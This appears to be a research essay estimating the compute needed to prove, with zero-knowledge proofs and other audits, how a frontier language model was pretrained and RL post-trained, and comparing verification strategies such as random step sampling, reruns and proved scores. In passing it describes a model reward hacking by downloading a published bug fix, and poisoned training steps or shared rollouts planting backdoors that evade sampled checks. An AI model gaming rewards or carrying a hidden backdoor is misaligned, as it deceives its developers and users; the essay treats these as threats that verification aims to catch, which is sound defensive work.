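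Even if pretraining compute has grown a lot, RL compute has probably grown too. Shen and colleagues found that RL is more productive on a better base model, so a developer that improves its pretraining has more reason to do RL. If a developer had already reached equal compute in the two stages and then increased both tenfold, S would stay at 2. If it increased only pretraining tenfold, S would rise to 11, which therefore looks like an upper limit unless the developer increased pretraining even more or cut back its RL.

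### The disclosure that would decide between them

The most useful disclosure would be the ratio of RL tokens to pretraining tokens in the final runs of two successive frontier models. The developer should count discarded rollouts separately and say whether it used large models as graders. Anyone could then calculate r for both models and see whether it rose or fell.

If r rose with total compute, that would support the pattern in the chess experiments, or a budget in which only RL is growing. A steady r would fit either a balanced budget or a fixed best split. The level of r would help distinguish these two, since Ord's estimates imply about 33%. A fall in r would support the case for renewed pretraining.

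OpenAI could make its perplexity chart much more informative by adding this ratio for GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 and the factor by which pretraining compute grew between them. The growth factor would show whether OpenAI had used more pretraining compute or only used it better. OpenAI could publish these figures without revealing either model's size or total training compute.

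## Turning post-training compute into a proving bill

The saving factor S compares the compute needed for two proofs but doesn't give the amount for either. Estimating that amount requires knowing how much compute it takes to prove each token of training, and the published measurements cover only small networks and adapter runs. Taken at face value, they imply that proving one RL step of MiMo-V2.6-Pro would take about 15 GPU-years (one GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year), though the true figure is probably much higher. They also suggest that proving RL with long rollouts takes more compute per training FLOP than proving pretraining does, which would lower S.

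### Measured costs of proving a training step

Kaizen, a system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, proves every update in a deep network's training. Liang and colleagues put its proving time at about 15 minutes per iteration for VGG-11, an image classifier far smaller than current language models. Later systems handled models with billions of parameters by proving only the adapter updates.

| System | What one step covers | Hardware | Proving time per step |
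|---|---|---|---|
| VeriLoRA, timed by Liao and colleagues | Adapters on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, one training example | One A100 with 80 GB | 122–249 s, with 156–554 s more for commitments |
| VeriLoRA, timed by Xia and colleagues | Adapters on models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, 64 to 2,048 tokens | One A100 with 80 GB | 38–253 s (7 billion), 45–327 s (13 billion) |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning, timed by Akgül and colleagues | Adapters of rank 8 or 16, 2,048 tokens, model size not reported | Two to four GPUs with 80 GB | 16.8–31.2 s |

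The table doesn't show that Verifiable Fine-Tuning is faster than VeriLoRA, though it appears several times faster. Part of the difference comes from its use of two to four GPUs, which puts each step at between 34 and 125 GPU-seconds. Without the model's size, we can't tell whether the rest comes from a better prover or a smaller model.

Reported proving times also differ in which steps they include. Liao and colleagues report the time for generating commitments separately and say that it makes up most of the elapsed time. For the slowest model they tested, including it raises the total from 249 s to about 800 s. Xia and colleagues leave out one-off setup, such as committing to the frozen weights, because a prover can spread that work over a whole run. They warn that the published systems also differ in security level, number format and input length, and they decline to rank them.

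Even the slowdown relative to ordinary training is uncertain. Xia and colleagues cite a factor of about 1,000 for VeriLoRA from the original work, but when they ran the system on a 7-billion-parameter model, they measured 5,000 at 64 tokens and 11,100 at 2,048. Calculating the bill from seconds per token avoids choosing between these factors, though its accuracy still depends on the timings.

### Why proof cost does not follow FLOP

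Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the FLOP in training, but it takes relatively little work to prove. For example, passing 2,048 tokens through a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix takes about 34 billion multiplications, but the input, weights and output together contain only about 34 million numbers. Once the prover has the product, the sumcheck takes work proportional to the size of those matrices, not to the number of multiplications.

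Softmax is the opposite case, since it adds very little to the FLOP count but takes a lot of proving. In attention, the model computes a score for each pair of tokens, and softmax turns those scores into weights. A model with 32 attention heads working on 2,048 tokens has about 134 million scores in each layer if the prover includes every pair. In VeriLoRA, the prover splits each score into five digits and looks up each digit in a table of 65,536 entries, which makes about 670 million lookups per layer. Xia and colleagues found that lookups took 27% to 39% of VeriLoRA's proving time.

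Intermediate values also add to the computation and memory that proving needs. VeriLoRA represents each one as a field element about 254 bits long, whereas the numbers in ordinary training have 16 bits or fewer. Multiplying two field elements takes several integer operations. Proving one adapter step on a 7-billion-parameter model allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and the work fits on an 80 GB chip only because the prover handles the layers one at a time.

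Xia and colleagues' measurements from November 2026 separate the costs that grow with the text from those that don't. For the model with 7 billion parameters, they found:

| Input length | Opening the fixed weights | Opening intermediate values | Total proving time | Total per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | about 11.5 s | 6.2 s | 38 s | 0.59 s |
| 512 tokens | about 11.5 s | not given | 76 s | 0.15 s |
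| 2,048 tokens | about 11.5 s | 54.6 s | 253 s | 0.12 s |

The cost per token falls at first because the work on the weights is spread over more tokens. But each extra token also gets more expensive. Between 64 and 512 tokens, an added token costs about 0.085 s, and between 512 and 2,048 it costs about 0.115 s. Attention would produce this pattern, since the number of token pairs grows with the square of the length. A curve through the three totals, with n as the number of tokens, is:

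proving time ≈ 33 + 0.076n + 0.000015n² seconds

A curve with three constants can pass exactly through almost any three points, so the good fit isn't evidence that the formula is right. The curve is still useful for rough extrapolation. Its squared term overtakes the linear one at about 5,000 tokens, which is short for a modern RL rollout.

### The relative cost of proving RL

None of these systems provides a measured value of k for RL, so this whole subsection is inference. The main reason to expect k to be above 1 is the length of rollouts. A token in a 128,000-token text has, on average, 32 times as many earlier tokens to attend to as one in a 4,000-token text. Proving each token would cost about 14 times as much in the longer text if the curve above holds at that length, which is more than 60 times the longest input measured.

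The FLOP per token also rise, but only about threefold for a model of this size. Proving a FLOP would therefore cost about four times as much, so k would be about 4 for a developer that pretrained on texts of 4,000 tokens and ran RL on rollouts of 128,000. With k = 4, a compute ratio of 10% gives an S of 3.5 instead of 11. (If r leaves out attention, as the rule of 8 does, k has to be 14, because the missing FLOP no longer appear in r.)

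Proof cost rises faster than FLOP as texts get longer, because attention makes up more of the work and produces more values per FLOP for the prover to account for. In a layer 4,096 numbers wide, computing one ordinary output takes about 8,200 FLOP. In a model whose attention heads are 128 numbers wide, computing an attention score takes only about 256 FLOP, and the prover then has to put that score through softmax.

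The effect is smaller for MiMo-V2.6-Pro because 60 of its 70 layers attend to only 128 tokens. At an average rollout length of 130,000 tokens, RL involves about four times as many token pairs per token as early pretraining, which used 32,000-token texts. Applying the curve's squared term to only a seventh of the layers means an RL token costs about 2.5 times as much to prove as an early pretraining token. That would lower S from 200–280 to roughly 85–115. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi later extended the pretraining texts to 256,000 tokens, so the average k for the whole run is probably closer to 1.

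#### New commitments after every update

Full-weight training needs a new commitment to all the weights after every step. Adapter runs avoid this, so full-weight training takes more compute to prove than the adapter measurements suggest. Pretraining also changes all the weights, so whether these commitments raise k depends on how many tokens each stage processes between updates.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Xia and colleagues cite a commitment scheme that takes 463 s on a server processor to commit to 268 million numbers and prove a statement about them. At that rate, each update to the 671 billion weights of DeepSeek-R1-Zero would take about 13 days on one such server. An R1-Zero step contained roughly 2 to 5 million tokens. Xia and colleagues measured a proving time of 0.16 s per token for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving the step's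 tokens would take 4 to 9 GPU-days, so the commitment could take longer than proving the rest of the step. Proving a pretraining step of an assumed 60 million tokens would take about 110 GPU-days, and the commitment would add only 12%. On these numbers, the smaller RL batches alone would make k between 2 and 4.

The effect is reversed for MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Each of its RL steps contained about 3 billion tokens, 50 times as many as the assumed pretraining batch. Commitments would add less than 1% to the time needed to prove RL but about 18% to the time needed to prove pretraining, which would lower k to about 0.85. This calculation mixes timings from a server processor and a GPU. Commitments would matter less in every case if proving a token takes more than 0.16 s.

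#### Generation and grading

Generating a rollout takes one pass through the network for each new token, but a proof doesn't have to repeat that process. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves that a finished sequence is correct as a whole, instead of proving the growing text again after every token. In RL, the prover may be able to save more, because one proved forward pass could serve for both generation and training if the weights haven't changed since the model wrote the rollout. The proof would then cover 6 of the 8 FLOP in the usual rule, and k would fall to 0.75.

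Xiaomi's method rules out most of that saving, because its rollouts can lag several updates behind the current weights. The update rule also uses the probability that the model gave each token at generation. A complete proof therefore has to track which version of the weights produced each token. It also has to show that the prover drew the tokens with the declared randomness and didn't select the rollouts it preferred.

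Grading can add work that a FLOP count leaves out. Coding makes up 68% of MiMo's RL tasks, and much of the grading involves running tests on the model's code. Proving that a test suite ran correctly means proving the execution of ordinary software. A verifier could accept the test results as given, but the proof would then not show that the rewards were genuine. If the grader is a model, the proof has to cover its forward passes. Verifiable Reward-Model-as-a-Service, the idea behind *VRMaaS* (2026), applies to this part of RL, so the proving cost of grading may be measured before that of the rest of the RL step.

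k is probably above 1 when rollouts are much longer than pretraining texts or RL batches are small. Very large batches and shared forward passes could bring it below 1. A range of 1 to 4 is reasonable for planning, but the upper end is a long extrapolation from one adapter system.

### The bill for one step of MiMo-V2.6

Xia and colleagues measured 327 s for an adapter step on a model with 13 billion parameters at 2,048 tokens. Converting this to a time per token requires the batch size. Liao and colleagues report timing batches of a single example, and Xia and colleagues ran the same code without changing what it proves. If Xia and colleagues also used one sequence per batch, the time is 327 / 2,048, or 0.16 s per token.

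An RL step for MiMo-V2.6-Pro used 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens. Taking 3 billion:

3 × 10⁹ tokens × 0.16 s ≈ 4.8 × 10⁸ s ≈ 15 GPU-years

At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to about $270,000. This estimate is for an adapter step on a model with less than a third of Pro's active parameters, and it assumes that a long rollout costs no more per token than a 2,048-token text.

There is also reason to suspect that the 327 s covers only one layer of the model. For the model with 7 billion parameters, Xia and colleagues measured 253 s and described this as 11,100 times as long as the plain training step. The plain step would then have taken 23 milliseconds, which is plausible for a single layer but too short for the whole model. Passing 2,048 tokens forwards and backwards through 7 billion parameters takes at least 5.7 × 10¹³ FLOP, or about 180 milliseconds on an A100 even at its peak 16-bit speed.

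They also timed zkLLM, which proves only the forward pass. It took 47.8 s for one layer of a model with 7 billion parameters at the same length, or about 25 minutes for all 32 layers. VeriLoRA uses similar techniques and must also prove the backward pass, so it is hard to see how it could finish the whole model in about four minutes.

If the timing does cover one layer, the whole model with its 40 layers would take 40 times as long. The table shows both readings, applying the same cost per token to RL and pretraining:

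| Work proved | Tokens | 327 s covers the whole step | 327 s covers one of 40 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One RL step | 3 billion | 15 GPU-years ($270,000) | 600 GPU-years ($11 million) |
| All 30 RL steps | 90 billion | 460 GPU-years ($8 million) | 18,000 GPU-years ($320 million) |
| Pretraining | 30 trillion | 150,000 GPU-years ($2.7 billion) | 6 million GPU-years ($110 billion) |

zkLLM provides a separate check. Its developers reported 803 s for a forward pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, the forward pass alone would take 37 GPU-years for one RL step, more than twice the 15 GPU-years that the first reading gives for the forward and backward passes together. The 15 GPU-years should therefore be treated as a low estimate.

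Either way, proving pretraining costs about 330 times as much as proving all of RL. Proving generation separately adds a further third to the RL bill and reduces this ratio to 250, which agrees with the values of S calculated from FLOP. This agreement follows from the table's assumption that cost per token is the same in both stages, so it doesn't test whether k is 1.

#### Adjustments for the real run

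Pro has 42 billion active parameters, about 3.2 times as many as the measured model. Full-weight training also takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, while an adapter step takes about 4 because it skips the gradients of the frozen weights. If proving cost grows in proportion to FLOP, these two differences together multiply every figure in the table by about five. A factor of five may be too high, since Xia and colleagues' proving time rose by only 29% when they moved from 7 to 13 billion parameters. But if they timed only one layer, their comparison leaves out part of the growth, because the larger model also has more layers.

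Memory may be a problem before time is. The step with 13 billion parameters needed more than 40 GB of memory at 2,048 tokens and ran only on an 80 GB chip. At 130,000 tokens, each full-attention table would be about 4,000 times as large. The prover would have to divide the attention for a single rollout into many pieces and prove that they fit together. The bill does not include this extra work.

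Verification also takes time. At 2,048 tokens, Xia and colleagues measured 47 s to verify one adapter step with 13 billion parameters. An RL step of 3 billion tokens contains about 1.5 million pieces of that length, and checking each separately would take more than two years on one machine. The prover therefore has to combine the pieces into one certificate. Akgül and colleagues report final verification in under 200 milliseconds with this approach, though combining the pieces adds to the prover's work.

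Proofs of different steps and rollouts can run in parallel if the prover has saved the intermediate weights. With 10,000 GPUs and perfect scaling, proving all of MiMo's RL would take 17 days on the first reading, and proving its pretraining would take 15 years. On the second reading, RL would take almost two years and pretraining 600 years. A large company could therefore produce a proof on the first reading, but only if it left out pretraining. On the second, even the smaller proof would be hard to justify, although S is the same on both readings.

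### What faster provers would change

Proofs of inference have improved quickly but are still far from handling frontier models. In DeepProve, Gailly and colleagues report proving about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 86 for a small version of Google's Gemma 3, which they describe as 20 to 60 times faster than earlier work. They reached 1,855 tokens per minute by spreading the proof over several machines. Even at that rate, proving 3 billion tokens would take about three years, and GPT-2 has only about 1/340 as many parameters as Pro uses on each token.

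Xia and colleagues nearly reproduced one of DeepProve's results for Gemma 3, reaching 57 tokens per minute on their own server compared with the reported 64. But they couldn't get the system to run a 7-billion-parameter model in any configuration they tried, so the result is good evidence about small models but weak evidence about how the cost of proving grows with model size.

The startup Attestable claims to prove inference much faster. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an analysis of the company's August 2026 launch, reports its figure of 53 tokens per second for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on a single H100. At that rate, proving the forward pass for 3 billion tokens would take about 1.8 GPU-years, compared with 37 for the smaller model in zkLLM.

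Nobody outside Attestable has reproduced its claim. The company calls its figures alpha results, and as of 12 August it had released nothing that would let others run the test. It hadn't named its proof system or published a security analysis, so outsiders couldn't check whether it gained speed by weakening security. The system accepts at most 16,000 tokens, while MiMo's rollouts averaged 110,000 to 150,000. It also converts matrix products to 8-bit integers. noze cautions against using ratios between such different tests to measure progress.

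If the claim is true after all, and proving training costs three times as much per token as proving inference (the same ratio as their FLOP), then proving one RL step would take about 5.4 GPU-years. Proving all 30 steps would take about 160 GPU-years, or $2.8 million at $2 per GPU-hour, slightly more than the $2.62 million that Xiaomi spent on RL. Proving pretraining would take about 54,000 GPU-years, or $940 million, about 60 times the cost of the pretraining itself.

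#### Hardware and number formats

Specialised hardware tends to speed up a whole proof less than its headline figures suggest, because a proof consists of several kinds of work. Xia and colleagues cite one system that used a GPU to speed up sumcheck about eightfold, but the whole proof by a factor of only 1.27 to 1.64. Opening commitments took 26% of VeriLoRA's proving time for a 7-billion-parameter model at 2,048 tokens, so eliminating that work entirely would make the proof only about 1.35 times as fast. Xia and colleagues also made four engineering changes to zkLLM. Some helped and others hurt, and the total time went from 29.1 s to 29.0 s.

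A closer match between training arithmetic and proof arithmetic could help more. If a developer trained in an integer format that the proof system could use directly, the prover would get most intermediate values from the training run instead of recomputing them. It is still an open question whether training in such formats preserves a model's quality.

*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) instead describes proofs that allow both the prover and the verifier to round their calculations. The verifier accepts any result within a small distance of the exact answer and, with high probability, rejects any result beyond a larger distance. This is relevant to the objection that fixed-point proofs verify a different computation from the one the chips performed.

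The result is theoretical and does not yet reduce the compute needed to prove training. For a circuit with N operations, the prover needs on the order of N log N operations to compute its messages, in addition to running the circuit. Specialised sumchecks for matrix products avoid most of that work, as the example with 34 billion multiplications shows. The method applies to circuits made of additions and multiplications, so softmax would need an approximation. Small permitted errors at each training step could also add up over thousands of steps and let a dishonest prover steer the weights. Das and colleagues control how errors accumulate across the layers of one circuit, but a training run would need a similar guarantee across all its updates.

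Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues are more optimistic that developers can verify frontier training. Their design includes committing to the computation while it runs, which Xia and colleagues expect to take much less compute than proving every step. The proposal relies on equipment that can observe traffic between machines at full network speed, and building that equipment remains an open problem. Early commitments would prevent the developer from changing its records later, but they wouldn't reduce the compute needed to prove any individual step.

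#### Speed-ups that leave S unchanged

A prover that speeds up both stages equally lowers c, the compute needed to prove one FLOP of pretraining, without changing k. The saving factor S stays the same because c cancels out of it. A 100-fold speed-up would cut the first reading of the MiMo bill from 460 GPU-years to 4.6 for RL and from 150,000 to 1,500 for pretraining, so pretraining would still take about 330 times as much GPU time to prove.

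With 10,000 GPUs, the pretraining proof would take 55 days instead of 15 years, and the RL proof would take four hours instead of 17 days. A developer might then prefer to prove the whole run, particularly if it planned to build several models on the same base model.

S changes only when a speed-up helps one stage more than the other. DeepProve and Attestable's system prove inference, so they would mainly help with generation and model graders. If proving generation became free and nothing else changed, k would fall from 1 to 0.75, and S would rise only from 2 to 2.3 when both stages use equal compute. Cheaper proofs of long-context attention could raise S much more. For a developer with an r of 10%, lowering k from 4 to 1 would raise S from 3.5 to 11.

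## Choosing what to prove when post-training is large

When post-training uses as much compute as pretraining, proving only post-training still takes half the work of proving everything, and for a frontier model even half is far from feasible. A developer can reduce the work further by proving one small stage, accepting the rollouts without proof, reusing a proof of the base model, proving a random sample of steps, or proving how well the finished model scores. All of these except reusing a base proof leave part of the training history unproved. For a frontier model with r near 1, the most useful combination is probably a random sample of steps and a proved score, although it could still miss a single poisoned step.

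| What to prove | What the verifier learns | What remains unproved | Effect of a larger r on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small stage | The developer ran that stage as declared | All training before and after it | None |
| Updates on committed rollouts | The weights came from training on that text with those scores | Where the text and scores came from | Cost rises, at about three quarters of the full rate |
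| The base once, then each release | The full history of every release | Nothing | The saving from reuse shrinks |
| Random steps | False steps are probably rare | Any step outside the sample | None, if the pieces checked stay the same size |
| A score on an auditor's inputs | The finished weights reach that score | The whole training history | None |

### One small stage

Suppose a developer's last step before release is a supervised run on 100 million tokens that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. For a model pretrained on 30 trillion tokens, like MiMo-V2.6-Pro, this run takes about 1/300,000 as much compute as pretraining, however much RL came before it. At 0.16 s per token, the timing used in the MiMo estimate, proving the run would take about half a GPU-year, or 20 GPU-years if that timing covers only one layer.

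The proof would show a regulator that the developer ran the declared safety training on the declared data. It wouldn't cover the earlier RL, which could have given the model a hidden behaviour that the safety training fails to remove. It also wouldn't cover later updates. The proof ends at a commitment to the weights, so the verifier has to check that the deployed model matches that commitment. Otherwise the developer could train the model further and keep showing the same proof.

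A small stage is worth proving only if it contains the training that the verifier cares about. In *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi reports that early versions of its model tended towards reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the task, for example by downloading a published fix for the bug it was meant to repair. Xiaomi countered this in mid-training, using examples in which the model recognises and corrects its faulty reasoning, and in RL, by giving confirmed cheating a reward of zero. The short supervised stage comes between these two, so a proof of that stage alone would not cover either measure.

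### Rollouts as committed data

A developer can commit to its rollouts and their scores as it would to an ordinary dataset, and prove only the updates. If it trained on every rollout, leaving out generation removes a quarter of the work (2 of 8 FLOP), which only raises S from 2 to 2.3 at r = 1.

The reduction is larger when the developer discards rollouts, because a full proof has to cover those too. It is 40% if the developer keeps half the tokens it generates and 57% if it keeps a quarter. Xiaomi filters its rollouts, so its reduction would be above 25%.

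The reduction is smaller than it looks from budgets, because much of the time spent on generation is idle chip time, which adds nothing to a proof. Generation took 43.8% of Pro's RL budget, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from RL post-training, reports that it takes most of the running time.

In exchange, the verifier loses any assurance that the model wrote the rollouts. Xiaomi's loss function multiplies each token's contribution by three numbers: an advantage, which reflects how well the rollout scored; a ratio that corrects for changes to the weights since generation; and a mask that can exclude the token. If these numbers are unverified inputs to the proof, the developer can train the model towards or away from any text. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) studies a similar attack on RL training shared by several parties, in which dishonest participants share answers written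 to plant unwanted behaviour in the others' models.

Projects that collect rollouts from outsiders have a way to restore some of this assurance with less overhead. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a 4-byte fingerprint for each token, computed from 32 of the model's internal values, with some tolerance for rounding differences between chips. A validator that has the weights can run the text through the right checkpoint and compare the fingerprints. For the roughly 90 billion tokens in Pro's RL, the fingerprints would total about 360 GB. On their own, they show only that the text passed through the checkpoint, so a developer could still write a rollout by hand and compute its fingerprints afterwards.

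This check is simplest when a single checkpoint produces each rollout. The decentralised RL system in *INTELLECT-2* (2025) typically rejects rollouts from outdated checkpoints. Xiaomi's rollouts can span several checkpoints, so validating them would require knowing which checkpoint produced each part.

Proving only the updates suits an auditor who can read the rollouts and wants to know that no other text went into the weights.

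### One base proof for several releases

A developer that post-trains m releases from the same base needs to prove pretraining only once. If k = 1 and proving pretraining costs one unit, proving m whole runs separately costs m(1 + r) units. One base proof and m post-training proofs cost 1 + mr. Dividing the two gives the saving:

saving from reuse = m(1 + r) / (1 + mr)

| Releases | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 1 | r = 3 |
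|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| No limit | 21 | 6 | 2 | 1.3 |

As the number of releases grows, the base proof adds almost no work per release, and the saving approaches 1 + 1/r, which is S. Reusing the base proof therefore never saves more than leaving pretraining out of the proof, but the verifier still gets the full history of every release.

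Reuse saves more when each release continues from the one before, because the developer can then reuse the earlier post-training proofs too. Suppose four successive releases each add a quarter as much compute as pretraining. If proving pretraining takes 1 unit of compute, proving each release's whole history separately takes 1.25 + 1.5 + 1.75 + 2 = 6.5 units. Extending a single chain of proofs takes 2 units, which reduces the total by a factor of 3.25, even though the last release has an r of 1.

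A proof can be reused across releases only if they all descend from exactly the same checkpoint, which outsiders can't confirm even for the OpenAI models that reportedly share GPT-4o as a base. Somebody also has to produce the first proof, which for Pro would take at least 150,000 GPU-years with current provers. Once proofs take much less compute, reuse will make most sense for an open base model that hundreds of companies fine-tune, since its developer could publish one proof for all of them.

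### Random steps

A developer can commit to all of its checkpoints, let the verifier draw some steps at random, and prove only those. The draw has to come after the commitments, because a developer that knew it in advance could run just those steps honestly. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) bases the draw on a number that doesn't exist until the developer has committed, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain. Its verifier reruns the chosen segments instead of asking for proofs, but the chance of catching a fault is the same.

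If a share s of the steps is false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of missing every false step is at most (1 − s)ⁿ. If 1% of steps are false, the chance with 300 checks is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, whatever the length of the run. If Pro's pretraining used 60 million tokens per step, it took 500,000 steps. Proving 300 of them would take about 90 GPU-years instead of 150,000, again at 0.16 s per token.

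The chance of finding a single false step in that run is 300 in 500,000, or 0.06%. One false step can be enough to do serious harm, since a few poisoned examples can plant a backdoor, as Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B*. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes a worse case, in which an attacker claims a normal number of steps between two checkpoints but actually trains for many more, on poisoned data. A false step could even replace the weights with those of a different model.

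The verifier can make such a swap harder by also checking the steps in which the weights changed most. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes this strategy in an earlier scheme called proof-of-learning, but notes that attackers have found ways around that scheme. To avoid the extra checks, a cheating developer would have to spread the change over many steps, which would make random checks more likely to find it. The strategy doesn't help against one poisoned batch, which need not move the weights unusually far.

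A verifier can also concentrate its checks on the parts of training where a cheater would gain most, an extension that *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes but doesn't test. If a run of 10,000 steps ends with 100 steps of safety training, a verifier with 300 checks could cover all 100 of those and draw the other 200 from the rest. It would be certain to find any false step in the safety training. If 1% of the other steps were false, its chance of catching at least one of them would fall from 95% to 87%.

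#### Committing to the checkpoints

Committing to the weights could take more compute than the proofs. Liang and colleagues needed 124 to 142 s on an A100 to commit to each billion weights. Pro has 1.02 trillion weights, so one checkpoint would take 35 to 40 hours, and all 500,000 would take more than 2,000 GPU-years. Committing after every fifth step would cut this to about 430 GPU-years. Each of the 300 sampled segments would then contain five steps, which would raise the proving work from 90 to 450 GPU-years. The total of about 880 GPU-years is close to the lowest that any commitment interval would give. Ordinary hashes take much less compute than these commitments, but the prover would then have to show that the hashed weights are the ones used in the proof.

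Storing the checkpoints is also a problem, because each one takes up about 2 TB at 2 bytes per weight. Nguyen and colleagues have the trainer commit to one epoch (a pass through the data) at a time, so that it can delete every segment the verifier doesn't draw. They found that this reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17. They acknowledge a weakness when the total number of draws is fixed, presumably because a trainer can tell when few are left.

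A larger r doesn't increase the number of checks, but large RL batches make each check take more compute. Pro's RL stage had only 30 steps, fewer than the 300 to be drawn. If Xiaomi extended the stage until r reached 1, it would have about 7,000 steps. Each step contains about 3 billion tokens, so proving 300 of them would take 4,500 GPU-years. The developer could divide each step into pieces of 60 million tokens, but it would have to commit to each piece's share of the gradient and prove that the shares add up to the update.

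#### Tests so far

Nguyen and colleagues tested their method on 2,700 training runs, and the detection rates roughly matched the formula, but their networks had only 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. They also tried to detect cheating from gradient statistics alone, which failed when a fabricated run replayed statistics from a genuine one.

The system in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) records a fingerprint of the weights at every update and replays a random selection of updates during training. For the largest language model tested, with 2 billion parameters, it added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory. The overhead is this low partly because the practical version relies on an obfuscated program running on the trainer's own machine and assumes that the trainer can't forge or alter it. A regulator with reason to distrust a developer might not accept that assumption.

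Even a modest chance of detection may deter a company with many customers. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a paper on auditing commercial fine-tuning, gives the example of a provider that tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks of work. A customer who checks ten blocks has about a 65% chance of detecting the tampering. If the provider cheats three customers this way and each checks ten blocks, the chance that at least one detects it is 96%. This reasoning is weaker for a frontier developer with a single secret to hide and much to gain from it.

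### Rerunning the training

If someone else can repeat the training, the verifier may not need a cryptographic proof. In Verde, a client gives the same job to two or more providers. If their results differ, the providers compare hashes of their checkpoints to find the first step where they diverged, and then the first operation within that step. A referee recomputes that one operation to see who was wrong. The client gets the correct result as long as at least one provider is honest.

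Running the job twice at least doubles the cost. Arun and colleagues put the total at less than ten times the cost of the original computation, compared with at least 10,000 times for a cryptographic proof. Leaving out pretraining cuts the cost by the same factor S with either method, but repeating a whole run, pretraining included, is at least conceivable.

The providers must get exactly the same numbers, even on different chips. Donaghy and colleagues trained Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, using software that always adds numbers in the same order. Anyone can replay any step of its pretraining on a single device and compare the result with a published hash. On the full cluster, this made training about five times as expensive as with well-optimised standard software. At that rate, Pro's pretraining would have cost about $75 million instead of $15 million. The low estimate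 for proving it is $2.7 billion.

Open-1B's pretraining took roughly 86,000 steps, too many for one person to replay, so Donaghy and colleagues want many independent auditors to check a few steps each. If the auditors chose steps at random, they would need about a million replays to cover every step. Assigning the steps would avoid most of that repetition. Checking every step would also catch a single poisoned step that a random sample missed, but it requires the developer to publish its data and checkpoints.

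RL is harder to repeat because the tools and graders must also behave the same way each time. Xiaomi runs many of its office-work tasks on local copies of software in sandboxes it can reset to a fixed state, which would help. But a replay would also need a record of exactly where Xiaomi interrupted each unfinished rollout.

Rerunning the training suits open models and customers who can afford to pay for it twice. A frontier developer is unlikely to hand its weights and data to a competitor, and few other organisations have enough chips. Unlike a proof, rerunning also doesn't let a single party verify the result for itself, as Xia and colleagues note.

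### A proved score

An outcome certificate avoids the training history altogether. In zkLLMPoT, the system of Liang and colleagues, the order of events keeps the developer from preparing for the test:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts text, and a range of acceptable scores.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor reveals the test sequences.
4. The developer runs the committed model on them and proves the score.

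The auditor accepts if the proof is valid and the score is in the range. The auditor needs new sequences for the next model because the developer has now seen the current ones.

For a test of 512 tokens on one A100, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 s for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 s for one with 13 billion. Verification takes less than half a second. Committing to the weights of the smaller models takes another 138 to 206 s, but the developer can reuse that commitment in later audits. Liang and colleagues got all these figures by timing the main operations separately, on synthetic numbers, and adding up the results, not by timing a complete proof.

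If the figures hold, 1,000 test sequences would take about 36 hours for the model with 13 billion parameters, however long its training.

The certificate proves the model's score, but not how the model was trained. A developer could reach the score with undeclared data or far more RL than it admits to, and the model could still have a hidden behaviour that the test doesn't trigger. Liang and colleagues warn against reading a certificate as a broader guarantee of safety or provenance. The certificate also covers only a single pass over a given text, so it can show how likely the model is to produce a particular refusal, but not how it would behave over a coding session of 130,000 tokens.

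A certificate is more useful to a customer who mainly cares about the result. Liang and colleagues cite published work in which further training on biomedical text lowered a model's loss on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. A customer could hold back some examples and ask the provider to prove that the fine-tuned model does better on them than the base model.

### Matching the proof to the case

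A customer's adapter run is usually short enough to prove in full. Akgül and colleagues report 17 to 31 s per step, so proving 1,000 steps would take five to nine hours. The compute ratio hardly matters here, because the customer doesn't need a proof of pretraining.

An open model with r between 0.4% and 5% has S between about 250 and 21, so proving only post-training saves at least 95% of the cost of proving all of training. If the developer also publishes its training data, outsiders can rerun training steps for much less than a proof would cost.

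When r is near 1, neither proving post-training alone nor reusing a base proof saves more than half the compute needed to prove both stages. For a model of Pro's size, sampling both stages would take roughly twice the 880 GPU-years estimated for pretraining, or about two months on 10,000 GPUs. If the timings behind that estimate cover only one layer, it would take more than a year. The developer could add a full proof of its final safety run and a certificate for the finished model with little extra compute.

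| Case | What to prove | What the verifier still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's adapter run on a public base | The whole run, or a score on examples the customer kept back | The base model, and with a score alone, how the provider reached it |
| An open model with modest RL | All of post-training from the published base, or random reruns if the data is public | Pretraining, until one base proof for all releases is affordable |
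| A frontier model with r near 1 | Random steps from both stages, the whole final safety run, and a score on the auditor's inputs | That no step outside the sample is poisoned |
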